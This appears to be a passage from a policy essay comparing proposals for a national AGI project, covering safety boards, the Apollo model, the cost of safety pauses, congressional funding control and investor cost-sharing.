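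Most of the other safeguards are meant to give the board and project leaders reliable information. The project would have its own auditors, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. Staff could raise concerns anonymously through a representative. A group independent of the builders would track China's progress, because the builders might exaggerate it to justify going faster. Researchers at a national laboratory would develop ways to verify an international agreement to slow down. The project would also limit how much it let AI speed up its own research.

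These rules could stop the project for a long time. Hastings-Woodhouse expects nobody to be able to write a convincing safety case for much more advanced models without scientific breakthroughs, and accepts that following the rules would delay AGI. A government might then own a very expensive cluster that it couldn't use for its main purpose while the chips lost value. The paper also leaves the concentration of power, Hadshar and Davidson's main objection, for others to study.

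### Apollo instead of the Manhattan Project

Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat, and Craig Martell, a former head of AI at the Pentagon, propose a more open national project in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). They argue that a secret military program would encourage a race with China and make the public distrust AI. They compare AI to nuclear power, which lost public trust partly because people associated it with nuclear weapons, even though by the pair's count it caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years.

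Their model is the Apollo program, which was public and run by civilians. The government would pay for safety research, power plants, shared data, AI education and technical approaches that companies neglect. It would also help small businesses adopt AI. At Apollo's peak share of GDP, the new program would receive about $132 billion a year. Spending all of that on clusters would buy about 3.5 gigawatts a year at Epoch AI's average price, but the program would have much less for computing after paying for its other work.

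Openness would make it harder to keep secrets from China. Chessen and Martell think trying to keep knowledge about AGI secret would probably fail, but they still want to protect the most expensive models from theft. The program could therefore publish its goals and budget while keeping its best models secure.

The Apollo comparison is less reassuring about an arms race, because Apollo was itself part of a race with the Soviet Union. Civilian leadership and a peaceful purpose therefore wouldn't necessarily make China feel less threatened.

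### What a safety pause would cost

A safety pause stops the training or use of a more advanced model until its developers understand the risks. It doesn't have to shut down the cluster, because the chips can still be used to run older models or for safety research. Shutting down the 10-gigawatt site for three months would waste about $19 billion, since the owner would save little besides electricity. Renting the site out for those three months at the rates paid in long contracts would bring in $25 to $50 billion.

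Debt matters most for a company with little other income. Alphabet's other businesses could easily cover its interest during a pause. OpenAI would owe nearly $5 billion for three months' rent on the finished Ohio campus, plus whatever it owed on the chips. OpenAI could stop training a new model and still earn money from its existing ones, but withdrawing a dangerous model that customers were already paying for would be much harder, because those payments would help cover the rent.

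Investors can also force a slowdown by refusing to provide more money. But a fall in a company's share price, like Alphabet's in October, doesn't show that its model is unsafe. Losing new funding would delay construction, while existing chips would keep running. A company short of cash might even release a model sooner to bring in revenue.

This is an argument from incentives. A company's accounts show how much rent and interest it owes, but not whether its lenders would accept a delay for safety reasons.

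### Whether Congress could stop a project in time

Public funding should make a pause easier in two respects. A government cluster wouldn't have to earn enough to pay rent or satisfy shareholders, and Congress could attach conditions to the money, such as requiring the safety board's approval before each large training run.

The yearly budget vote is a slow way to stop an unsafe model, though. Berg and Ho assumed a training run of 100 days, so three runs could finish between budgets. Congress could pass an emergency law sooner, but if the project were secret, few members might know that one was needed. A board that could stop the work immediately would be much more useful than a budget vote.

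Stable funding also weakens Congress's control. Harris and Harris want the project to have no-year money so that stopgap budgets don't freeze it. They acknowledge that Congress rarely agrees to this because doing so gives up some of its power over the budget. Once the agency has signed large contracts, Congress also has less uncommitted money to cancel.

During a government shutdown, the builders could keep working while some of the safety staff who supervise them stayed home, which is the opposite of a safety pause. Congress could prevent this by funding the safety staff for as long as the builders are funded.

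Public spending also creates its own supporters, including contractors and members of Congress whose districts gain jobs. They don't always win, and Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider despite them. But the collider was over budget and unfinished, so its cancellation is weak evidence of whether Congress would stop an AI project that was working. Private clusters have local supporters too, such as Pike County, which would lose yearly payments if buildings closed.

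Fear of China could matter more than local jobs. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that if the government centralized AI development to beat China, leaders might find it harder to pause, even with a larger lead. They don't test this claim against history, but Hastings-Woodhouse provides a partial test by noting that several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious. This is only one wartime case, but it shows that a government project can also take risks to win a race.

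### When investors and taxpayers both pay

Harris and Harris doubt that the government could pay for the whole project. They cite an estimate of $300 billion for the hyperscalers' infrastructure spending in 2025. The four largest companies now expect to spend more than twice that in 2026. Harris and Harris also think Congress would provide enough money only after alarming demonstrations of AI's power, when it might be too late to build a secure project.

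Under one proposal, investors would keep paying for more capable AI, while the government would pay for security, oversight and research on keeping AI under control. Investors would receive the profits from any model the project could sell safely, and perhaps tax breaks.

This would spare taxpayers most of the cost, but it would bring commercial pressure into the government's safety decisions. Investors would earn nothing from a model until officials approved its sale, so they would have a strong reason to lobby for approval. Harris and Harris recognize that the companies could gain too much influence over their regulators. Congress could limit that risk by making sure that the officials who approve a model don't depend on its sales for their salaries or budgets.
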